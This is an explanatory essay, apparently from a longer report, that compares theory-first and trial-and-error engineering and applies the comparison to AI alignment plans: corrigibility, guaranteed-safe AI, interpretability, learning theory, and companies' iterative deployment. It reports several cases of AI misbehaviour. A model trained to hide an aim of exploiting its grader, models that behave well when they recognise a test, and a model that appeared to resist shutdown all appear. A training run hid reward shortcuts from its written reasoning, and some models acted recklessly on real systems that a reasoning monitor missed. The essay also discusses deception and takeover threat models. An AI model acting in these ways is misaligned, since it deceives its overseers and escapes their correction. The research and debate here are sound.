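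Follower drugs, which use a mechanism that an earlier drug has shown to work, get less attention but may be the most useful part of the comparison. Researchers found 83 small-molecule followers by starting from targets and only 30 by phenotypic screening. Tinkering did best at finding new mechanisms and theory at exploiting known ones, much as theory helped more with improving aircraft and steam engines than with inventing them.

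Even so, the categories overlap. Researchers with a target usually still test thousands of compounds against it. According to *The value of translational biomarkers to phenotypic assays*, researchers in many successful phenotypic screens used earlier knowledge of the disease to choose what to measure.

### Mokyr, Taleb and who deserves the credit

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr distinguishes knowledge of how nature works from instructions for making or doing something. He calls the knowledge of nature that supports a technique its "epistemic base". In his theory, people can discover a technique with almost no base, but they will then find it hard to repair, improve or adapt. A wider base makes tinkering more productive, partly because it rules out things not worth trying.

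Suppose a device involves ten choices, each with two options. A tinkerer with no theory faces 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions. If theory settles four of the choices, only 2⁶, or 64, remain. The tinkerer still has to find the right one by trial, but has one-sixteenth as many versions to search.

Canning fits Mokyr's argument well. In 1810 the French confectioner Nicolas Appert published a method of preserving food by sealing it in jars and boiling them. It worked, although nobody yet knew that microbes spoil food. In the 1850s the British navy found that many large cans of meat had gone rotten, probably because the heat had not reached the middle. In the 1890s, after Louis Pasteur's work on microbes, Samuel Prescott and William Underwood at MIT identified bacteria that survive boiling and worked out the heating time and temperature each can needed.

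Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, thinks historians give theory credit that belongs to practice. In *Antifragile* (2012) he imagines professors who lecture birds on flying, watch them fly, and then write papers crediting the lectures. He argues that practitioners get something to work, and academics explain it afterwards and then write the history. For example, he says that traders priced options well by rules of thumb before economists published a formula in 1973, and that engineers developed jet engines by trial and error without really understanding the theory.

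Taleb also explains how people can succeed without understanding. If each trial costs $1,000 and one in 200 earns $1 million, then 200 trials cost $200,000 and bring in $1 million on average, even if the tinkerer doesn't know which will succeed. But Taleb insists that this works only if the losses stay small. If every trial carried a 1 per cent risk of ruin, the tinkerer would have only a 13 per cent chance of surviving all 200.

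The jet engine is a poor example for Taleb's larger claim. Trial and error did solve the combustion problem, but Whittle wrote his thesis years before he had an engine to explain. The Cornish steam engines, which improved through careful tinkering, would be a better example. Mokyr can reply that Cornish engineers already knew a good deal about steam and pressure, and that Woolf lost years because of a gap in that knowledge.

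Mokyr's account fits more of the evidence, including the follower drugs, because it allows for tinkerers coming first. Taleb's complaint is a useful check on it. To show that theory helped, a historian needs evidence that the inventor knew the theory at the time and made a different choice because of it. Whittle's thesis and the Wrights' propeller calculations provide such evidence, but nobody has found any for Newcomen.

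## AI alignment plans that require understanding first, and their rivals

Researchers who want to understand AI systems before deploying them disagree about what they need to understand. Some want a theory of how minds pursue goals. Others want proofs that a system will stay within safe limits, a way to inspect its internal workings, or a theory of how training data shapes what it learns. The leading AI companies mostly follow a rival plan, in which they build each system, test it, correct its faults and release it in stages.

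### A theory of agency and goals

MIRI has taken the strictest position. According to MIRI (2025), its main work from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research on building superintelligent AI without catastrophe. Much of this research asked how any agent with goals would behave, whatever it was made of.

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and three colleagues examined the problem of how to build an agent that lets people switch it off. Suppose an AI system assigns a value of 10 to finishing its task and 0 to shutting down. It then has a reason to disable its off switch. If its designers raise the value of shutting down to 20, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If they set both values at 10, it has no preference between the two, and so no reason to keep the switch working. Soares and his colleagues found no scheme that fully solved the problem.

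In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares complains that AI is no longer a science. Researchers once tried and failed to develop a working theory of thought. They later found that they could make more powerful systems by training huge networks on large amounts of data, which taught them little about thinking. Under the licensing scheme Soares sketches, several teams would first have to show that they understood existing systems. They might write programs by hand that do things only trained networks can do now, or predict a system's odd faults before anyone observes them.

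Soares doubts that anyone will get that far. Researchers who learn how an AI system works will probably see how to make it more capable before they see how to align it. Without a mature science, regulators cannot judge companies' claims that a model rarely misbehaves or cannot yet deceive people. Even a good theory would face a test that no laboratory can reproduce. Soares compares laboratory testing to making a man the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power. The man may behave well only because the townspeople can still throw him out.

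Soares therefore recommends stopping and looking for another route. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky want people to become more intelligent first, for example by uploading their minds to computers, and to leave alignment to these enhanced humans.

MIRI has largely stopped trying to develop the theory itself. In 2024 it parted ways with the researchers who worked on the foundations of agency. A reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) objected that a pause in AI development is useful only if somebody spends the extra time on the problem. MIRI now concentrates on warning the public and proposing an international agreement. It has money to continue. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in $3.4 million of its $6 million goal,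 and that two more large donations followed, one of them for $10 million. Some of the theoretical work continues elsewhere. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" among its projects.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) asks developers for a mathematical guarantee of safety, which requires three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate.

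For an AI system that runs an electricity grid, the world model would describe how power flows when the system opens or closes a switch, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout. The plan requires a guarantee, but nobody would have to explain how the neural network reached its decisions.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that can tell a test from real use might also behave well only during tests.

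The world model may be wrong too. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system will meet its specification with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the grid controller acts once a second and the world model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time, the guarantee falls to 90 per cent after 100,000 steps, or about 28 hours. Keeping it at 99 per cent for a year would require an error rate of about one in three billion per step.

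Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, describes a way to manage with shorter guarantees in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Engineers give the grid a second, simpler controller as a backup. Before each action, the verifier checks whether the backup could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If it could not, the backup takes over instead.

In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark proposes a legal ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, unless its makers can put quantitative limits on its risks.

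### The trouble with specifying harm

In the first thesis of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a specification:

P(the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000

A verifier can prove that an AI system is safe only if somebody defines harm mathematically and supplies a world model that predicts it. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody can do this for the most worrying dangers. A true statement from a chatbot can mislead people if a user repeats it out of context, and the chatbot's designers cannot know where that will happen. Dickson thinks researchers would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely whether a new virus is harmful. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and the human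 body has about 36 trillion cells.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes a related objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Ammann replies that a world model can be inexact if it errs on the safe side. To show that a virus cannot infect people, researchers would only have to check that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell. They would reject every virus that might get in, which would also block some useful gene therapies. Ammann's answer is a good one for viruses, but DNA can do harm in other ways, for example by giving a bacterium the gene for a poison.

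Guaranteed-safe AI suits power grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well, but Ammann also concedes that it does not seem promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended. The plan tries to confine a powerful system and still get useful work out of it, rather than give it good goals. Tegmark's law would therefore probably rule out any general-purpose assistant that counted as AGI, unless somebody found another way to limit its risks.

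AI can help people write world models, but it is hard to tell whether those models are correct. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a case study in which GPT-5 usually produced formal models with valid syntax, but their accuracy remained uncertain.

### ARIA changes its aims

ARIA has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. In the programme's first thesis, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper". AI would help experts write world models and specifications, and people would audit them. AI would then search for a proof that a new system kept the risk of harm below a set limit, and developers would deploy the system only if a trusted program accepted the proof.

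Dalrymple hoped governments and companies would agree to use the most capable AI only inside such safeguards. For the agreement to hold, the safeguarded systems would have to earn more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI could. They would also have to make the world safe enough to release superhuman AI within 15 years.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million competition to train AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded expectations, so ordinary models would probably soon be able to do much of what the specially trained systems were meant to do. Ammann then took over as programme director and published a new version of *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026.

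| | First thesis, 2024 | Second thesis, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A workflow for proving AI systems safe before deployment | Open-source tools that help AI agents and people model and verify critical systems |
| Wider aim | International agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand attacks and accidents |
| The £18 million | Training AI for the gatekeeper workflow | More work on the tools |
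| First applications | Electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and telephone networks | Cybersecurity, then other critical systems |

Ammann's reasons for the change are that AI has advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first thesis was an understanding-first strategy. The second is mainly a plan for checking what AI systems produce, such as code and chip designs, and leaves companies free to deploy the systems that produce it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends proofs for the software and computers around AI, and grants that these proofs cannot remove every risk.

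The new plan also depends partly on its rivals. Ammann writes that how much AI agents can help depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and asks whether it is safe to assume that the best models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. The programme ends in 2027.

### Interpretability before deployment

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wants their methods to work like a medical scan for AI. Before releasing a powerful model, a company would scan it for tendencies to lie or seek power, correct them through training, and scan it again. Amodei aims for these scans to reliably detect most problems by 2027, and expects them to become a key part of how companies test and deploy their most capable models. He does not ask for a law requiring them.

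Single units in a network are hard to interpret because each usually responds to many unrelated things. In 2024 Anthropic used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activity of one of its models into more than 30 million "features", many of which match recognisable ideas. Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. When somebody asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps produce "Austin". But Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so researchers have found only a small fraction.

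In 2025, Anthropic tested the idea of scanning a model for hidden aims. Its researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that graded its answers, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong. The three that could study the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging, but some of the evidence came from searching the training data, which does not require understanding the network.

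The same year, Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The researchers found signals that seemed to represent the idea that a situation was artificial or a test. When they suppressed these signals, the model sometimes behaved worse. Conversations alone could not have shown how much of the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests.

Some interpretability researchers have given up the goal of understanding networks completely. In March 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published that December, recommended starting from a practical safety problem, trying the simplest method first and measuring whether it helps. In one case, a Gemini model had seemed to resist shutdown in order to finish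 a task. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that the instructions had confused it. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared.

Leo Gao of OpenAI replied that full understanding was still worth pursuing, because people who know why a system works can better judge what it will do in new situations. If Nanda's approach prevails, companies will get tools that find some faults, as good tests do, but they won't have evidence that no serious fault remains, which a strict deployment rule would require.

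### A theory of learning

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) observes that companies' alignment methods are ordinary training methods with different data. Rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics problems makes it better at reasoning, while rewarding it for answers that people prefer makes it more helpful. Hoogland concludes that alignment means choosing the right data, and that developers need a theory that predicts what a model will learn from it.

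The difficulty is that two models can do equally well on the training data and behave differently afterwards. One may have learned the intended task while the other only pretends to be aligned. Singular learning theory tries to predict which solution training will favour. For each solution, it calculates a quantity called the free energy, which is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss and λ measures the solution's complexity. The theory favours the solution with the lowest F.

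λ measures how precisely a model's settings must be chosen to keep its loss low. If a model has one adjustable number, w, and its loss is w², the loss stays below 0.0001 only when w is between −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss is w⁴ instead, w can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The second solution has a lower λ, ¼ instead of ½. In a large network, a solution with a low λ works with a wide range of settings, so training is more likely to find it.

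Now compare a simple solution with a more complex one that fits the data slightly better:

| Training examples | F of simple solution (L = 0.101, λ = 20) | F of complex solution (L = 0.100, λ = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,194 | 1,461 |
| 1,000,000 | 101,276 | 100,691 |

The simple solution wins with 10,000 examples and the complex one with a million, with the switch at about 386,000. The two losses differ by only 1 per cent, so a developer who watched only the loss might miss a change that greatly affected performance on new data.

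The theory describes an idealised learner that weighs every possible solution. Real networks learn by making many small adjustments, so researchers have to check each prediction by experiment. Hoogland acknowledges this gap. *You Are What You Eat*, which Hoogland wrote with colleagues, argues that a shallow understanding will not be safe enough, though the talk does not propose a ban on deployment. Nobody can yet use the theory to choose data that will reliably give a large language model a particular set of values.

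### The AI companies' plan

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic rely mainly on experience. They train a model, test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and correct what they find. They often give it to their own staff or a few outside testers first. Then they release it more widely, watch for problems and apply the lessons to the next model. Before deployment they want evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, and that evidence can come entirely from tests.

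In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained that it now expects AGI to arrive through a series of increasingly capable systems rather than in one sudden jump, so that people can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. Google DeepMind made the same assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). If more computing power and research bring fairly gradual gains, its researchers will have time to discover where their safety methods fail. They plan to train models to be aligned, and to monitor and restrict them in case the training does not work.

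OpenAI followed this procedure in 2026, when limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that its tests had missed. The plan is much less specific about far more capable systems. Ammann complains that the companies mostly intend to have a better idea of how to handle those systems by the time they need one.

Part of their answer is to have AI do much of the alignment research. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another by playing its users and simulating its surroundings, and a third model scores the results. Anthropic also had AI agents look for the hidden aim that its human teams had searched for. The agents' speed makes them useful, but a single agent found the aim in only 13 per cent of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Soares objects that AI will be able to speed up capabilities research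 long before it can do the hard parts of alignment.

The companies also set many of their own conditions for deployment, and can change them. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker commitment, arguing that a pause by one company would do little good if its competitors carried on. Under the new policy, Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on risk.

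### Millidge's case for experiments

The companies' plan has a defence that does not depend on commercial pressure. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that nobody can solve alignment in advance by theory alone. A theorist can go in many directions at each step, so the number of possible arguments grows exponentially. Theorists also make mistakes that they cannot reliably notice without experiments. If each step of an argument has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a 30-step argument has only a 21 per cent chance of being right throughout. Where evidence is scarce, many theories fit it equally well, and rival schools can argue for decades without settling anything.

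Millidge wanted researchers to deliberately produce deception and other faults in weak models, where they could study them safely. Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind when it trained a model to have a hidden aim.

This is a strong argument against relying on pure theory, but a weaker one against understanding AI before deploying it. Soares also wants scientists to test their theories on existing systems, and Hoogland's theory needs experiments at every stage. Researchers could run these experiments without releasing more capable models to the public, although companies would then learn less from ordinary use.

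Millidge accepts that the experiments might not be enough, because lessons from weak models may not apply to much stronger ones, and people may be unable to contain a strong model long enough to study it. In that case Millidge shares Yudkowsky's pessimism and sees little option but to build the best possible theory from the available evidence and hope it works the first time.

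## Whether the historical record supports requiring understanding first

Millidge and Soares disagree about theory and experiment, but both fear an AI system so powerful that nobody could correct it after a failure. People draw opposite lessons about such a system from the history of engineering.

One lesson is that understanding-first strategies will fail:

1. When people who waited for a theory competed with people who built something and corrected it, the builders usually won.
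2. AI resembles the technologies in which this happened.
3. A company that waits until it understands its AI systems will therefore fall behind companies that don't wait.
4. The leading companies decide what gets deployed, so a plan that holds its followers back will not make AI safe.

The other lesson is that such strategies are necessary:

1. Tinkerers made machines safe by noticing failures and correcting them.
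2. They could do so only because enough people survived each failure to learn from it.
3. Superintelligent AI might kill everyone, or take control, the first time it fails.
4. Nobody should therefore build it until they understand it well enough to make it safe at the first attempt.

Builders did not always get ahead of theorists. British theorists fell behind while they waited for a complete account of lift, but in nuclear energy theory came before the device, and theory gave Whittle his reason for trying a jet engine. The argument also conflates wanting a theory with refusing to deploy without one. Almost nobody in the seven cases refused to use a device until a theory showed it to be safe, so the record cannot show how often such refusals fail. In the nearest example, physicists worked out before the first atomic test whether a bomb could ignite the air, and this does not seem to have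 delayed them. Insisting on an answer causes little delay when the answer is quick to find, but Soares doubts that anyone will find the answers about AI in time.

The argument that understanding must come first has a different gap, because theory might also fail at the first attempt, as it did with the Tacoma Narrows Bridge and Castle Bravo. If people can trust neither theory nor trial and error, they have a reason not to build superintelligent AI, but no reason to expect a theory to make it safe.

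### How iterative design can fail

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives the most detailed argument that developers of advanced AI won't be able to learn from their failures. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) assumes that humanity will probably survive if developers can see problems and keep fixing them. Wentworth concludes that safety researchers should concentrate on how this process could fail.

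Two of these problems are familiar ones. An AI system's abilities might jump so suddenly that its design has to be right already, or the system might behave well to deceive its developers. Wentworth thinks several less dramatic problems are more certain to arise.

Developers may train a system to hide its faults. In a hypothetical example, a software executive pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and they soon write programs that fail without reporting anything. Wentworth thinks companies do something similar when they train AI on human ratings, because this rewards any fault the raters overlook. In one experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

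Developers may also not know what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test of an engine would have revealed what the lead did to people over decades. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI system for a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works perfectly, but never thinks to ask whether people could turn it into a bomb.

Finally, developers can only improve what they can measure. A campaigner can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It is much harder to learn this way how to help Bob decide whether to vote for her, because he may say he is satisfied whether he was helped or manipulated.

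A commenter objected that Wentworth treats iterative design as something that either works or fails, when training on human ratings might fix some faults, hide others, and still leave people safer than before. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible faults anyway, because customers complain about them, and said the chance that iterative design fails to align AGI is close to 1.

Max Harms, who has proposed building AI whose only aim is to remain open to correction, thinks this is too confident. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* imagines an AI system as capable as a thousand very bright people working together. The system accepts correction in situations like those in its training, but perhaps not in others. Its developers can read its reasoning, control how many copies run, set traps for it and study its internals. Harms still considers the project reckless, but asks whether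 it is certain to fail.

Harms groups Wentworth's reasons into three dangers and guesses how likely each is to cause disaster: 25 per cent for a sudden jump in ability, 50 per cent for deception and 70 per cent for confusion about what the developers want. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.11

or about 11 per cent. If the dangers overlap completely, so that any team able to avoid the likeliest one also avoids the others, the chance rises to 30 per cent. These numbers have no data behind them, but they make it clear that Harms disagrees with Wentworth about certainty and not about whether the project is wise.

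Harms expects a system trained to accept correction to search its own reasoning for faults and report them. Wentworth answered that training can reward reports that look like the result of that search, but cannot directly reward the search itself. Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A pupil who passes one test may have cheated or memorised a trick, but passing each harder test is more evidence of understanding. Wentworth thinks people who measure something easy instead of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related, and may not even change their minds in the right direction.

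Whitehouse was misled by his measurements on three thin wires, but Durand and Lesley's model propellers were a good guide to full-size ones. Because substitute measurements sometimes work, Wentworth's general rule cannot justify near-certainty. Engineers who used substitutes successfully had usually compared them with the real thing, which developers cannot yet do for superintelligent AI.

### One critical try

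In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, accuses Yudkowsky of confusing two claims. Christiano agrees that people must succeed on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before it. He argues that researchers can study small models of alignment failures, and that they can set standards for interpretability and see whether they meet them.

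Christiano thinks companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so commercial failure may not force them to solve it in time. Most engineers never had this problem. For example, a steam pump that could not lift water lost its customers, whereas an AI system with dangerous aims could satisfy its customers for years.

Hubinger wants researchers to do much of their learning on models they have deliberately made misaligned. Researchers who planted a hidden aim themselves can check whether training has removed it, which may be impossible in an ordinary model. Hubinger suspects that the best evidence for a training method will eventually have to come from such tests, because people will no longer be able to judge the most capable models directly. The tests would make the first critical try less risky, provided that artificial faults resemble the ones that arise naturally.

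How much anyone can learn beforehand also depends on how different the critical system is from its predecessors. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into a time before AI is strong enough to kill everyone and a time after. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, though the ideas have to work in the second. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, see no reason to expect a sharp boundary. They point out that Microsoft is hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can observe and correct problems. They run a company that sells training environments to AI developers, so they have a stake in the answer. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, has no such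 stake and also thinks Yudkowsky and Soares fail to justify a sharp boundary.

Gradual progress would help, but it doesn't guarantee gradual changes in behaviour. In Song and colleagues' simulation of the Tacoma bridge, a slightly stronger wind was enough to make the deck's twisting grow. Fermi could approach a threshold safely because he knew from theory which measurement would reach zero there. AI developers have no comparable measurement of how close a system is to being able to take control. A deceptive system might also behave well until it could take control. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to raising unfriendly dragons, which will be dangerous once mature, however slowly they grow.

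*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, proposes to avoid the jump by having each generation of AI align a slightly more capable successor, so that nobody has to align something vastly more intelligent than themselves. If the process takes 20 generations and each handover independently has a 99 per cent chance of success, the whole chain has an 82 per cent chance. With a 95 per cent chance per handover, that falls to 36 per cent. Smaller steps make each handover easier but require more of them, so the plan works only if the risk per step falls faster than the number of steps rises. It also needs a trustworthy AI system to start with, and critics objected that this assumes much of what the plan is meant to achieve.

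### Steam engines, rockets and alchemists

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, drew a widely shared scale of how hard alignment might be. It runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible". P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) tries to put numbers on the scale, mostly by asking AI models for rough estimates:

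| Problem | Estimated person-years of work |
|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million |
| P versus NP, up to early 2026 | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety and alignment, up to early 2026 | 3,600–27,000 |

The essay concludes that alignment is probably harder than making steam engines safe but easier than Apollo, and that researchers have done perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the work.

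The figures are very uncertain. For example, the estimate for steam engines includes 10,000 to 20,000 person-years of boiler inspection, but the 500 to 1,500 inspectors working for 45 years described in its note would give at least 22,500. The table also compares the safety of one machine with the whole of rocketry. Thermodynamics makes up only about 4 per cent of the work on steam engine safety, which fits the record of boiler explosions, where inspection seems to have helped more than theory.

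Hubinger uses Olah's scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger doesn't expect developers to fail in the "steam engine world", where faults are easy to detect, but thinks alignment may well be as hard as the Apollo programme, because developers have so far met only the easy versions of its problems. People can still read what a model did and judge whether it was acceptable. Developers have also done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a company. Such training could reward a system for acquiring money and power, and in early 2024 Hubinger put the chance that it would lead to a catastrophic problem at 20 to 25 per cent.

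Critics reply that even a problem at the steam-engine level of Olah's scale could be fatal. In about 1770 the French engineer Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle, which reportedly ran into a wall. Better brakes were not a deep scientific problem, but earlier steam engines had driven pumps, which needed no brakes, so Cugnot could not learn from them how to build brakes. He could repair the vehicle afterwards, but a developer who overlooked something equally simple in a superintelligent system might not get the chance to fix it. Olah's scale covers how difficult a problem is, not how many attempts people get at it.

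Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare AI alignment with alchemy. In their eleventh chapter, "An Alchemy, Not a Science", they argue that AI companies talk about their safety plans as alchemists did when "proclaiming their grand philosophical principles about how to turn lead into gold". Any plan for making gold in the year 1100 would have failed, no matter how many different plans alchemists offered. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore find no comfort in having half a dozen plans for aligning AI if they all come from an immature field.

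Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), objects that real alchemists did not write like that. Their texts were full of detailed procedures, and Isaac Newton's alchemical writings sound much like his physics. Alchemy is therefore a better warning than the book suggests, since even careful laboratory work produced no gold. But alchemists failed because no chemical process can turn one element into another, and nobody has shown that aligning AI with present methods is similarly impossible.

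In an online supplement, *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares offer a modern example. OceanGate fitted its submersible *Titan* with sensors to warn if the carbon-fibre hull weakened. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. The hull imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard.

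The loss of *Titan* is good evidence that a warning is useless to people who cannot interpret it or do not want to. It is weaker evidence about fields without a theory, because outside experts had warned OceanGate in 2018, and the company fired a director who had refused to approve crewed tests. A rule requiring independent approval might have saved the passengers without any new science.

The book also compares alignment with launching space probes, running nuclear reactors and securing computers, where small mistakes can cause complete failure. *IABIED Book Review* describes the reply that neural networks are much more forgiving. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model often does little harm, whereas swapping two parts of a rocket would destroy it. This is true, but tolerance of damage is weak evidence about a network's aims, because a network could keep working after such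 a swap and still be pursuing something its developers never intended.

### Visible and hidden failures in 2026

Evidence from AI systems is more useful than evidence from rocketry or alchemy. Two cases from 2026 bear on the conditions that have let tinkering work in the past, such as little harm from each failure, quick feedback and visible faults.

In October, Google published figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model. The model sometimes took shortcuts that earned a good score without properly doing the task. By accident, the training penalised it for mentioning such shortcuts in its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives these results:

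| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Of these, the number mentioned in the reasoning fell from 89 to 80 while the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking.

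This is the hidden fault Wentworth predicted, and it arose by accident. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Iterative design worked here because Google's researchers also examined the solutions, which let them detect the fault, and the fault was easy to correct. On a task where people could not judge the solutions, the researchers might have had only the misleading reasoning to check.

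In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models did not try to conceal their actions. Even so, the company found the incidents late. It disclosed three in July after searching about 141,000 test records, but missed a fourth, from January, until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

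Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it had said, based on the models' written reasoning, that they seemed to believe the targets were simulated. The complete record of the failure was not enough to explain it, and after more experiments Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

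The incidents were at least partly correctable. In a simulated version of the worst one, the model involved took seriously harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the situation was simulated, and this time they were right. The company found no single cause for the behaviour, and its pre-release tests had not indicated anything so severe.

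Small trials therefore predicted real use poorly, and feedback took up to seven months. The harm was small enough for Anthropic to learn from, but this was partly because the models kept to their assigned tasks. Both cases support the view that weak systems can teach developers about dangerous faults, but they also give developers good reason to doubt tests that find no problems. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman.

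### Losing a race without being wrong

Safer designs often lose competitions for reasons other than a fault in the method behind them. Roebling's plan for Wheeling and Eldridge's for Tacoma both lost to bridges that the wind destroyed. The buyers chose those bridges because they did not account for the cost of a collapse. The argument that understanding-first strategies will fail mistakes such losses for a fault in the method.

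Losing the race still matters to anyone who wants AI to be safe. Suppose a careful company's system would have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careless rival's would have a 20 per cent chance. If the careful company has a 30 per cent chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters, the overall risk is

(0.3 × 1%) + (0.7 × 20%) = 14.3%

The careful company has reduced the risk only slightly from 20 per cent. If a law made both companies equally careful, the risk would be 1 per cent whoever won. Anthropic gave a similar reason for weakening its promise to pause, and now supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify.

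Regulation has changed such competitions before. After 1853 every American steamboat owner's boilers had to pass the same test, so no owner could undercut the others by skipping it. AI is harder to regulate because a company in another country might continue developing it. Christiano considers an agreement not to build powerful AI a difficult political problem, of a kind governments have often failed to solve even when the danger was obvious.

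Kraus is more hopeful and expects visible harm from AI to alarm the public and lead to regulation before anyone builds superintelligence. In the book's story, a company trains a superhuman AI system without real safety testing, which Kraus called implausible in December 2025. By the autumn of 2026, the leading companies were testing their models and publishing some of their failures. Kraus was right about that much, though Anthropic's incidents show that testing can miss serious faults.

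### Approval without a known mechanism

Drug regulation shows that governments can control deployment without requiring a theory. In 1937 an American company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress also required evidence from controlled trials that drugs worked. Neither law requires a manufacturer to know how a drug works. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still disagree about how it steadies mood.

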